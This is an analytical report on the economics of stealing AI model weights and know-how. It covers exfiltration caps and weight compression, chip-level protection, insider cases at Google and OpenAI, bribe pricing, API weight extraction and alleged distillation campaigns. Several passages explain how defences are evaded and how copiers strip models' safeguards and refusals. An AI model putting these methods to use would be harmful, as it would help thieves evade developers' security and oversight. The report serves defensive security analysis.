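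RAND's specialists argued heatedly about caps, which some thought extremely useful and compatible with normal business and others thought ineffective and very harmful to it. Both sides may be right about the harm, depending on how the model is used. A cap of 10 gigabytes a day allows 2.5 billion tokens, if each token takes up about 4 bytes of text. That is 2.5 million tokens each for a thousand researchers, but only 2,500 each, or fewer than 2,000 words a day, for a million customers. Such a tight cap therefore suits a model that the developer uses internally better than one it sells to the public.

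A slow theft gives the defender more time to notice. If, for illustration, the defender had a 1 per cent chance each day of discovering the copying, a thief who needed 2.2 hours would almost certainly finish, while one who needed 100 days would have a 37 per cent chance of finishing. A thief interrupted on day 60 would have only part of the file, which would probably be of little use. A cap may also make detection easier. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that ordinary monitoring methods may not cope with the volume of data in AI systems, and a cap reduces the volume to inspect. Acting on an alarm is expensive, though, because a developer that shuts down machines to contain a breach loses their computing time.

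A thief can weaken the cap by compressing the weights before sending them. Storing each weight less precisely shrinks the file but usually makes the model somewhat worse. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) argues that heavy compression makes this kind of theft practical. At a quarter of the original size, the copy takes 25 days to send instead of 100. The defender can respond by compressing the model's replies, since text generally shrinks much further than weights do. If replies shrink to a fifth of their size, the developer can serve the same users with a cap of 2 gigabytes a day, and the compressed weights then take 125 days to send.

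The next table applies these cases to the earlier invented example of a state-backed group. The group's 20 per cent chance of success is now its chance of reaching the weights. The calculation assumes that the 1 per cent daily chance of discovery applies throughout the copying, and that the copy loses its $50 million value evenly over 240 days as open-weight models catch up. The other terms stay the same. The final column covers a group that had already paid $5 million of its costs for earlier operations.

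| Case | Days to copy | Chance of finishing unnoticed | Value at completion | Expected return | Return with $5 million already paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 0.1 | 99.9% | $50.0 million | $1.5 million | $6.5 million |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 100 | 37% | $29.2 million | −$6.4 million | −$1.4 million |
| Same cap, weights compressed to a quarter | 25 | 78% | $44.8 million | −$1.5 million | $3.5 million |
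| 2 gigabytes a day, weights compressed to a quarter | 125 | 28% | $24.0 million | −$7.1 million | −$2.1 million |

With the cap in place, the theft loses money even for the group that already owns its tools. Compressing the model makes the theft profitable again for that group, and a tighter cap removes the profit. The margins are narrow enough that the compressed file's size matters more than the original's, so a developer should set its cap according to the smallest version of the model that a thief would still want.

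Even a strict cap doesn't stop someone who carries out a disk, and any cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. Thiergart and colleagues state the second condition and require other controls where it isn't met.

### Protection built into the chips

Encryption usually protects a file in storage and in transit, but a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an intruder who controls the machine can then read them. Confidential computing prevents this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the processor. The processor has to supply cryptographic proof of its identity and of the software it is running before it receives the key.

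Nearly all of RAND's specialists who raised the subject agreed that this was the right next step, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use on large models. Gaps remained in March 2026. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor to isolate their memory and check their code, and manufacturers do not promise protection against physical attacks on the chip. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations into one that leaks the weights. New security features take years to design, so an AI company has to persuade its chip suppliers to add them long before it needs them.

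RAND's scores suggest that a thief would need far more skill to steal weights protected by sound chip security, unless an unprotected copy exists elsewhere. A criminal syndicate has a 60 to 80 per cent chance of finding and using a previously unknown software flaw at an average company, but at most a 20 per cent chance of breaking through physical hardware security. Even a standard state operation has only a 20 to 40 per cent chance of breaking through that hardware security. A syndicate has a 40 to 60 per cent chance of exploiting a less secure copy of sensitive data, so chip security that covers only some copies of the weights may add very little protection.

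### What the thief pays after the theft

A thief who has the weights still needs chips, engineers and the model's architecture. RAND considers the architecture harder for the developer to protect than the weights, because it is small, many engineers need to know it, and one of them could leave with it memorized.

The hardware is affordable for private use. A terabyte of weights fits on eight chips with 150 gigabytes of memory each, with some room left for working data. At a rental price of $3 per chip per hour, running one copy all year costs about $210,000. Five engineers at $300,000 a year might need six months to build the software around it, adding $750,000. Training the model to stop refusing requests might occupy 64 chips for three days and cost about $14,000. These illustrative figures total just under $1 million.

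The thief pays to use the model only if the theft succeeds. In the invented example, where one attempt in five succeeds, this cost lowers the expected return by only $0.2 million, from $1.5 million to $1.3 million. It is therefore a weak deterrent for a state. It is a much greater obstacle for a criminal group, since RAND's ceiling for an entire OC3 operation is $1 million.

The cost of running a stolen model grows with use, but slowly at first. RAND's 2024 estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens implies that a billion tokens cost under $5,000. A thief would probably pay more than that, because large providers lower their costs by keeping their chips busy with many customers at once. A shortage of chips also hampers running a stolen model far less than it hampers training. The 16,000 Huawei chips on offer to DeepSeek, far too few to train a leading model, would run 2,000 copies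 of this model if they had the same memory as the illustrative chip. That is plenty for a weapons programme or a research team, but not for a service that competes worldwide.

### Why algorithmic insights are harder to contain

Measures that rely on the large size of the weights don't protect the know-how behind them. Under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief could send out a one-megabyte document describing a training method in about nine seconds. The thief may not need the network at all, since someone can pass on an important idea in a short conversation or read it off a screen. Know-how is also scattered, whereas a developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers.

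Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted RAND's method to this problem in July 2026. They identified 44 routes and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five attacker classes. The specialists they consulted rated human sources and careless handling as highly feasible routes for every class, including amateurs. An employee may accidentally give away a method at a conference or a party, which better software can't prevent.

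Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, giving each person and each system only the part of the knowledge it needs. As an illustration, if 500 people know a complete method and each independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 39 per cent. If only 50 people know it, the chance is 5 per cent. However, researchers can't easily build on work they are not allowed to see.

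The requirements become more demanding at each level. ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly good practice that many developers may already follow. ISL3 adds formal classification of documents, separated networks, checks on suppliers and a programme to detect insiders, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think an ordinary company could still manage it. ISL4 and ISL5 may involve shielded buildings, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Companies might need a government's help with some of this. The rules are likely to burden daily work more than those for protecting weights at the same level, because they have to cover conversations and documents as well as one set of files.

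A developer can protect its weights and its insights at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks the weights are the more likely target. But protecting insights also requires adequate protection for the weights, since a stolen model can reveal some of the methods used to make it. If a company spends heavily to protect only its weights, thieves who have the means to use its insights may target those instead.

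### Whether a determined state can be stopped

Some of RAND's specialists think no defence can stop the most capable states, and there is evidence for this view. Attackers have breached US intelligence agencies and the Iranian nuclear programme, both of which had strong reasons to invest in security. In 2024, RAND thought it infeasible to use standard products and practices to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. IFP also says no existing facility can both make full use of a leading model and protect it from such a state.

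A defence can be worth buying even if it sometimes fails. RAND defines SL5 as a system that could plausibly stop most top-priority operations, so some may still succeed. But if a state can steal the weights only through a top-priority operation, it has to use one of the few it can run. Delay also helps, because 100 days of copying would add to planning that may already take longer than the model's lead lasts.

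The argument from delay holds only if the stolen model loses value over time, as it does for a commercial rival but not for a thief who wants a weapon. If the model were worth a steady $1 billion to such a thief, and the costs in the invented example were unchanged, the theft would break even at a success rate of 0.85 per cent. The 10-gigabyte cap leaves the thief with a 7.3 per cent chance of success, so the attempt is still well worth making.

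Models that can do AI research are a harder case. Thiergart and colleagues designed their rules mainly for a company close to automating its own research, whose best models would be worth more for improving their successors than for serving customers. A thief with enough chips for the experiments could use a stolen copy in the same way, and its value might then grow over time. Making theft slower and more expensive is a sound aim for a model that competitors will match within a year. For the few models whose value lasts, the developer has to make theft very unlikely to succeed, and nobody has yet shown that this is possible against the strongest states.

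### What is known about actual thefts

By 2024, RAND had counted only two leaks of model weights, Llama and Miqu, and neither shows what it costs to break into a developer that guards its weights closely. The nearest comparisons are thefts of other secrets from companies that also build AI. In Operation Aurora, attackers used targeted phishing to access trade secrets of Google and other US companies, and the Lapsus$ group later took source code from Microsoft.

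RAND's count includes no weight thefts, but that is only weak evidence that none had happened. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner wouldn't find anything missing. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before being discovered, and many of the national security specialists it interviewed said that the great majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. A state that ran a stolen model only on its own machines would leave little evidence for outsiders to find. The public record therefore can't show how often attempts to steal closely guarded weights succeed, or how many have failed.

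## What it costs to use an insider, and what raises the price

An insider is an employee, contractor or supplier whose legitimate access an attacker uses against the company, with or without the insider's knowledge. Data caps, encryption and guarded networks are expensive to get past from outside, but an insider already has a badge, a login and colleagues who answer questions. The attacker's main expense is getting the insider's help, which depends on why the insider helps.

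### Five kinds of insider

| Insider | What the attacker spends | Defences that stop mattering | Defences that still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | A bribe or a job offer, and time spent finding someone who will accept | Firewalls, login checks, encryption of files the insider may open | Narrow access, review of logs |
| Coerced | The work of finding a secret or a relative to threaten; little cash | The same, and much of the deterrent effect of punishment | Confidential help for staff who report threats |
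| Deceived | An operative's time and a cover story | All computer security, if the secret comes out in conversation | Training, narrow access |
| Planted hire | A qualified candidate and a long wait | Firewalls, login checks, and identity checks if the name is real | Background checks, access that grows slowly |
| Supplier or contractor | A bribe, or an intrusion at a less secure firm | The developer's own hiring checks | Strict limits on what outsiders can reach |

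Planting a hire can be expensive even though the victim pays the salary, because the candidate has to win a job that many honest experts also want. If preparing one candidate costs $200,000 and one in ten gets a post with useful access (both invented figures), each success costs $2 million and may take years. That fits RAND's scoring of this route as realistic only for states.

Suppliers and contractors give an attacker more people to approach. An employee of one of Mistral's customers, for example, leaked its Miqu model, and Mistral had no part in hiring that person. Cleaners and maintenance staff may never log in to anything, but they can enter rooms where researchers leave plans on a whiteboard.

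### Linwei Ding and Google

In the best-documented insider theft from an AI company, the employee seems to have acted without being recruited by anyone. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software that helps AI chips run efficiently, and the job gave him authorised access to confidential information about its data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023.

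Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, then more than 1,000 when the US Department of Justice announced new charges in February 2025. The files covered Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. These were plans for the machines that train and run models, and prosecutors did not mention any model's weights in the charges.

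Google had more than basic security. It had guards, badge readers and cameras at most entrances. It required two-factor login, logged file transfers, compared badge records with login locations, and limited network access for staff who travelled to China. It restricted these trade secrets to employees who needed them for their work, but Ding was one of those employees.

Google also had a data loss prevention system, which is software meant to detect confidential files leaving the network. Ding copied the contents of files into another program and saved them in a different format before uploading them, which prosecutors say helped him avoid immediate detection. He took a thousand files over 346 days, or about three a day, and that pace can't have made him easier to detect. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reported that while he was in China promoting his own company, an intern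 scanned his badge at the office so that he would appear to be at work.

Google came close to catching Ding on 8 December 2023, when an investigator questioned him about a new batch of uploads. Ding said he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier files. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned. Around 29 December, Google learned that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It then searched his network history and finally discovered the earlier uploads, the first of which was 587 days old. FBI agents carried out a search warrant on 6 January, the day before his flight.

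Nobody appears to have bribed Ding, and the indictment does not allege that anyone paid him for the files. He stood to gain a senior job and a share in a company. In June 2022 the head of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, offered him the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock. He later founded his own company, Zhisuan, and circulated a document that proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

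A jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The evidence at trial included more than 2,000 pages of confidential material, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions, ruling that prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended, while taking the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

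The trade-secret convictions stood. Each carried up to ten years in prison, but on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day, followed by two years of supervised release. The prison term was still above the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*. Ding must also pay over $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the fine at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing. The US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

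### Abdulrahman Alfozan and OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and government briefings. OpenAI concluded that someone had put it there about two days earlier, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. On 9 October, FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025.

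Prosecutors have charged him only with intercepting conversations, and he has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers describe him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report relaying the Financial Times. OpenAI said after the arrest that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

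The room had no camera at the time. OpenAI says it used its own AI models to work out where the device came from and who had planted it. Cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The complaint alleges that he returned on 5 October and looked behind the television. Security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found a similar recorder with his wallet and identification.

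Prosecutors later described a longer episode, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). They said his computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September, and that he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. His lawyers deny that he has any special or covert ties to that government.

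On 24 November, a judge who had refused Alfozan bail in October ordered his release on a $1 million bond. Prosecutors had by then told the court they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, though they also said his computer held trade-secret material. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, according to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*. Alfozan faces up to five years in prison. The court has set his trial for 20 January, and his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

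### What detection time does to the return

OpenAI's two days apply to a single device, so they don't show that it was almost 300 times as fast as Google, which took 587 days. Antena 3 reports more than 160 hours of recordings, and one recorder can capture at most 48 hours in two days. If the prosecutors are right about the September meetings, three or four weeks is a fairer estimate of how long the recording went unnoticed.

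If an attacker paid an insider $1.5 million for meeting recordings worth $20,000 a day, the attacker would break even after 75 days. Detection after two days would leave the attacker with material worth $40,000, compared with $600,000 after 30 days and $11.7 million after 587 days. Paying in instalments can limit the attacker's loss from early detection, but it gives the insider less reason to take the risk.

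Fast detection protects documents less well than meetings, because an insider may copy the most valuable documents first. Prosecutors say Ding copied the design of Google's data-centre management software on about 1 June 2022, 11 days after his first upload. Google would have kept that design if it had caught him within two days of the first upload, but not if it had taken two weeks. A company can therefore rely on quick detection to protect its meetings, but it needs to limit who can open its most valuable documents.

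### The price of a bribe

An insider who cares only about money will want a bribe of at least *p* × *L*, where *p* is the chance of being caught and *L* is the lost earnings and penalties that would follow. If *p* is 30 per cent and *L* is $5 million, the minimum is $1.5 million. This assumes that the insider keeps the bribe even if caught. If the authorities would seize it, the insider keeps it only 70 per cent of the time, and the minimum rises to *p* × *L* / (1 − *p*), or about $2.1 million.

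The table applies both formulas to other invented cases.

| Case | Chance of being caught | Loss if caught | Minimum bribe if the insider keeps it | Minimum bribe if caught insiders lose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior researcher | 30% | $5 million | $1.5 million | $2.1 million |
| Same, weak monitoring | 5% | $5 million | $250,000 | $263,000 |
| Same, strong monitoring | 60% | $5 million | $3 million | $7.5 million |
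| Engineer with a penalty like Ding's | 30% | $2.2 million | $660,000 | $943,000 |
| Contract cleaner | 30% | $400,000 | $120,000 | $171,000 |

The estimate in the fourth row is based on the engineer losing five years' pay at $400,000 a year and paying about $200,000 in restitution and fines. It is low because it leaves out time in prison. It is still a better guide than the maximum sentence, which in Ding's case was ten years for each of the seven counts that survived. The cleaner has far less to lose than the researcher, and a state or criminal group will notice that it can get into the same room by paying the cleaner a small bribe.

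One real bribery case can be compared with these figures, although the bribes were for user data and not AI secrets. Ahmad Abouammo, a manager at Twitter, passed private information about critics of the Saudi government to a Saudi official. The bribes shown at trial included a $42,000 watch and two payments of $100,000, according to the US Department of Justice, as quoted in Townhall's *A Former Twitter Employee Has Been Convicted of Spying for Saudi Arabia* (2022). If being caught would have cost Abouammo $2.2 million, this $242,000 was enough only if he put the chance of being caught below 11 per cent. He may well have thought it was that low. FBI agents first questioned him in October 2018, nearly four years after the bribes began. He was sentenced to 42 months in prison.

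Insiders who underestimate the risk accept smaller bribes, which would help explain why RAND's specialists rated bribery as realistic for criminal groups with at most $1 million to spend. Monitoring won't raise the price of a bribe if staff don't know about it, though it may still catch thieves.

A competitor may be able to avoid bribery by offering the employee a job. The new employer gets whatever the person remembers, and the law punishes only the taking of protected secrets. The line between remembered knowledge and protected secrets is often disputed. OpenAI and Apple have been in litigation over claims that poached employees took confidential files, and Elon Musk's xAI made a similar claim against an engineer who went to OpenAI.

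### When the insider isn't doing it for money

The bribe calculation assumes that the insider weighs cash against the risk of punishment. An insider who believes in a cause also values the act itself. If a researcher values helping a foreign government, or publishing a model for everyone, at $2 million, the $1.5 million expected loss no longer deters them, and the attacker doesn't have to pay anything. Ding's hopes for his start-up motivated him in much the same way.

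Coercion replaces the bribe with a threat. The employee compares the expected loss from helping with the harm that would follow from refusing. A heavier punishment for helping may benefit the attacker once the employee has complied, because someone who has already handed over one document has more to fear from confessing. A company can reduce that fear by promising that staff who report a threat early will keep their jobs. It may also be able to help the employee deal with the threat, though it can do little if the people threatened are relatives in another country.

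People who are deceived into helping a thief don't weigh the risk, because they don't know there is one. The attacker pays for an operative's time instead of a bribe. An operative on $150,000 a year who spends six months befriending a researcher costs $75,000, a twentieth of the bribe in the first example, and may learn something useful without asking for anything that sounds secret.

### What the laboratories tell their staff

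OpenAI trains its staff to expect this kind of approach. In one training scenario, a spy with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and asks about work. The company warns that competitors and state-backed agents may offer employees money, try to seduce them or eavesdrop on them in cafes, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

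The practical advice at OpenAI costs very little to follow. Employees should not wear the company's logo outside the office, and should fit privacy filters so that neighbours on a train can't read their screens. They should also wipe whiteboards in case someone has compromised the kitchen or cleaning staff.

Warnings are more useful if employees also report approaches. In a hypothetical case, one person in ten would accept an offer, and the attacker keeps asking until someone accepts or tells security. If one in ten of those who refuse report the approach, the attacker has a 53 per cent chance of finding a willing insider before anyone reports the approach. That chance falls to 25 per cent if a third of them report it, and to 14 per cent if two-thirds do. An attacker can improve these odds by studying people before approaching them, but this takes time and costs money.

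Nobody has published figures on how often such approaches happen. Randy Watt told the Journal that one arrest means "half a dozen" others are still in place. But his firm sells threat assessments, so he has a commercial interest in the answer, and one arrest isn't enough evidence to estimate how many others there are.

### Comparing the controls

| Control | What it adds to the attacker's cost | What it costs staff | What gets past it |
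|---|---|---|---|
| Need-to-know access | More insiders to recruit, or a longer search for the right one | Slower research and less open discussion | Someone whose job requires the secret |
| Two-person approval | A second bribe, and a second person who may confess | Waiting, and reviewers' time | Memory, conversation, a reviewer who trusts a friend |
| Logging, with review | A higher chance of being caught | Privacy, and some false suspicion | Anything that never touches the company's systems |
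| Vetting | A stronger candidate and longer preparation | Slower hiring and intrusive questions | People who change after they join |
| Physical sweeps | A shorter life for each hidden device | Almost nothing | People who are in the meeting |

Need-to-know access works best when no single person knows enough to be useful to an attacker. If an attacker needs three insiders at $1.5 million each, the bribes total $4.5 million, and the chance that the company catches at least one of them is 66 per cent. Strict rules also slow research and may make staff afraid to speak. OpenAI recently dismissed three researchers over alleged breaches of its policies on sensitive information, according to The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device*. The researchers dispute the circumstances and say the dismissals could discourage employees from discussing safety.

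Two-person approval more than doubles the price of a bribe if each insider worries that the other will confess. If that worry raises the chance of being caught from 30 to 40 per cent, each wants $2 million, and the attacker pays $4 million for two insiders instead of $1.5 million for one. But if a thousand researchers each make one request a week, and a colleague spends 15 minutes checking each request, the company loses 250 hours a week, or the work of about six people. It therefore makes sense to require approval only for copying weights or opening the most valuable designs. Approval may also fail because colleagues readily do each other favours, as one did by scanning Ding's badge for him.

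Google already had a record of Ding's uploads but had no reason to look at it. If its investigators had searched his full history on 8 December, when they first questioned him, they would probably have found the earlier files three weeks sooner. Reviewing everyone's logs is harder because thieves are rare. In a company of 5,000 people, five of them thieves, software that flags 80 per cent of thieves and 1 per cent of honest staff would flag 54 people, 50 of them innocent. Investigating each of them for 20 hours would take about half of one person's working year. That is far cheaper than requiring two-person approval for everything, provided that investigators treat a flag as a reason to check rather than an accusation.

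Investigators can also use logs from company chatbots. The complaint alleges that Alfozan asked an internal AI tool about meeting rooms, calendars and the location of executive meetings. Such a tool speeds up an insider's search, but it also records what the insider wanted to know.

Vetting Ding when he was hired would probably not have stopped him, because he took his first files three years after he joined. Aviv Nahum, whose company sells software for detecting insiders, likewise criticises the practice of verifying a person's identity once and trusting them from then on. Regular checks on outside business interests seem a better use of the money. Ding hid two Chinese companies from Google while pitching to investors, and news of one of those pitches exposed him.

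Physical sweeps are the cheapest item on the list. Antena 3 reports that a routine check found the recorder at OpenAI. If searchers never miss a device, one planted at a random time stays in place for half the interval between sweeps on average, or three and a half days with weekly sweeps. Checking 20 rooms a week for half an hour each takes 10 hours. Recorders are also cheap, so the attacker loses little money when one is found. The bigger risk to the attacker is that the recorder may contain evidence of who planted it.

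It is sensible for most developers to start by sweeping sensitive rooms and reviewing logs, because neither places much burden on staff. Need-to-know rules and two-person approval slow research, so they should cover only the few secrets whose loss would be worse than the delay.

### Screening by nationality

Several Trump administration officials regard the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies as a national security weakness, and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing. A plausible mechanism is that a government can threaten relatives who live within its borders, which makes coercion cheaper, and can offer money and status to citizens who return. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme in 2023.

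The first argument against banning foreign nationals is that a ban would exclude many honest people. China supplies much of the world's best AI talent, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals. Suppose a laboratory has 5,000 employees, 1,500 of them foreign nationals, and that one foreign national in 1,000 is a thief, against one in 5,000 of the other employees. Excluding every foreign national would cut the expected number of thieves from 2.2 to 0.7, a fall of 68 per cent. The laboratory would also lose nearly 1,500 honest employees, some of whom would take their skills to a rival. The fivefold difference in risk is invented, and no public evidence establishes the real one.

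The ban would have less effect than this if attackers recruited citizens instead, since a citizen with debts may accept the same bribe. The Saudi official who wanted Twitter's data recruited Abouammo, a US resident born in Egypt, so a rule aimed at Saudis would have missed him. Suspicion based on origin also has a poor record in court. The China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme that began under the first Trump administration, led to a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin, according to The Wire China. Rights groups criticised the prosecutions, and the Biden administration ended the programme in 2022.

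A blanket ban therefore looks like poor value for a company that depends on foreign researchers. Screening is easier to justify for a small number of posts. If 50 people can copy the weights and 15 of them are foreign nationals, moving some of the 15 to other work costs much less than losing 1,500 colleagues. Even then, asking about debts, undisclosed employers and threats to family addresses the attacker's leverage more directly than checking passports, and the company can ask citizens the same questions.

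## Copying a model through its paid interface

An outsider who can't break in or recruit an insider can still pay for API access and try to copy the model from its replies. Exact extraction calculates some of the model's weights from the numbers the API returns, while distillation trains a different model to give similar answers. In published research, exact extraction has recovered only a small part of any large commercial model, so American developers worry about distillation instead.

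### Exact extraction

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered weights from models that OpenAI was selling at the time. They exploited the last step of a language model's calculation. Before choosing a token, the model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, *h*. It multiplies *h* by its final matrix of weights, *W*, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

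*scores* = *W* × *h*

OpenAI's Ada model scored each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary by multiplying a vector *h* of 1,024 numbers by a matrix *W*. The scores could therefore vary in only 1,024 independent directions, whatever the prompt. Anyone who collects a few thousand sets of scores can count those directions to find the length of *h*. They can also recover *W* from the same data, apart from an unknown change of coordinates that doesn't affect the scores.

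The APIs didn't return complete sets of scores, but the team could reconstruct them by combining two ordinary features. They recovered the whole final matrix of Ada and of Babbage, another small OpenAI model, for less than $20 in queries. They also found the length of *h* for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then ran the free version of ChatGPT, and estimated that recovering its final matrix would cost under $2,000. They warned the providers before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

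Those prices are a poor guide to the cost of copying a whole model, because the final matrix is a small part of it. An illustrative model with a trillion weights, a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and 16,000 numbers in *h* would have 3.2 billion weights in its final matrix, or 0.3 per cent of the total, and it can't run without the rest. A competitor who copied the matrix would learn something about the model's size but little else of commercial use.

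### How distillation works

Distillation needs two models, called the teacher and the student. The student can usually already write and reason to some degree. Its developer identifies the skills it lacks and collects requests that call for them. A program sends these requests to the teacher and saves the replies. The developer throws out wrong answers, duplicates and refusals, then trains the student on the rest.

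During training, the student reads a request and part of the teacher's reply, and gives a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adds up the student's error over the whole reply:

*Error* = − Σ log *P*(teacher's next token | request and reply so far)

A token in the teacher's reply adds 2.3 to the error if the student gave it a 10 per cent chance, and 0.7 if the student gave it a 50 per cent chance. The program adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total error, and repeats this over many replies. A developer that distils its own model can also train the student to match the probability the teacher gave to every other token. A customer usually sees only the tokens in the reply, and so needs more text to train the student equally well.

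A student can learn from the teacher's reasoning and its judgements about which answers are better, as well as from the answers themselves, according to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Reasoning is the intermediate work a model writes before it answers. Providers try to hide it because it can contain steps that the answer leaves out. Judgements are useful for reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts a task many times and training favours the attempts with the best marks. A student trained this way can find solutions that the teacher never wrote down. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude mark answers against a rubric for use in reinforcement learning.

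### What transfers and what doesn't

The student doesn't receive the teacher's weights, architecture or the methods used to build it, and its own size and earlier training limit what it can learn. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this limit in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the students' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but on harder tests the students improved little at tasks that the training examples didn't cover. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident style much better than its knowledge. The team concluded that developers of open models would gain more from starting with a stronger model than from more imitation.

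DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model reports a more favourable result. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them with R1's full reasoning. One of these students, a 32-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen, solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a mathematics contest. The same starting model solved 47 per cent after large-scale reinforcement learning without a teacher. The two papers don't directly conflict, because the 2023 students were smaller and learned from answers with little reasoning. But DeepSeek owned the teacher and could see all its output, whereas a customer of a closed model sees only what the provider reveals.

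Safeguards are the easiest part of a model to leave out of a copy. A safeguard classifier runs on the provider's machines, so the student model never acquires it, and the copier can delete refusals from the training examples. The skills that those safeguards restrict may still transfer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says a student can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even from exchanges that contain little about either subject. Anthropic bases this on its own research but gives no figures there, so the size of the effect is unclear.

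### The alleged campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Once a firm has its accounts and software in place, it can evidently switch to copying a better model at very little cost.

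Anthropic reported much larger numbers in September. It gave counts for five companies, which add up to about 190 million exchanges.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Alleged use of Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Collecting reasoning to train Qwen models; help with AI research |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | Answering Kimi customers' requests and saving some exchanges for training |
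| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Answering some customers' requests; collecting reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Collecting reasoning and cleaning it for training |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replaying its own users' conversations to Claude |

Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts and MiniMax of setting up a reseller through a shell company, but gave no counts for them. The totals are a poor way to rank the companies because they cover such different periods. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day over two weeks, more than half of Alibaba's average of 1.6 million. These counts also can't simply be added to earlier ones, because some of the periods overlap. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reported that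 Anthropic, in a June letter to two senators, attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. Most of that period falls inside the one covered by the September figures.

An exchange isn't the same as a training example. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean material it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems, which is ordinary engineering work even if the accounts were fraudulent. On the other hand, Anthropic can count only the exchanges it detects, so its totals may be too low.

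Over one ten-day period, Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude and passed Claude's answers off as Kimi's. A company that copies a model this way doesn't have to invent realistic requests, and its customers' payments cover part of the cost of the queries. The traffic is also inconspicuous, because Moonshot spread these requests over 5,380 accounts, or about six a day for each account. By comparison, Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from some 3,500 accounts, so each account averaged about one every 100 seconds, day and night.

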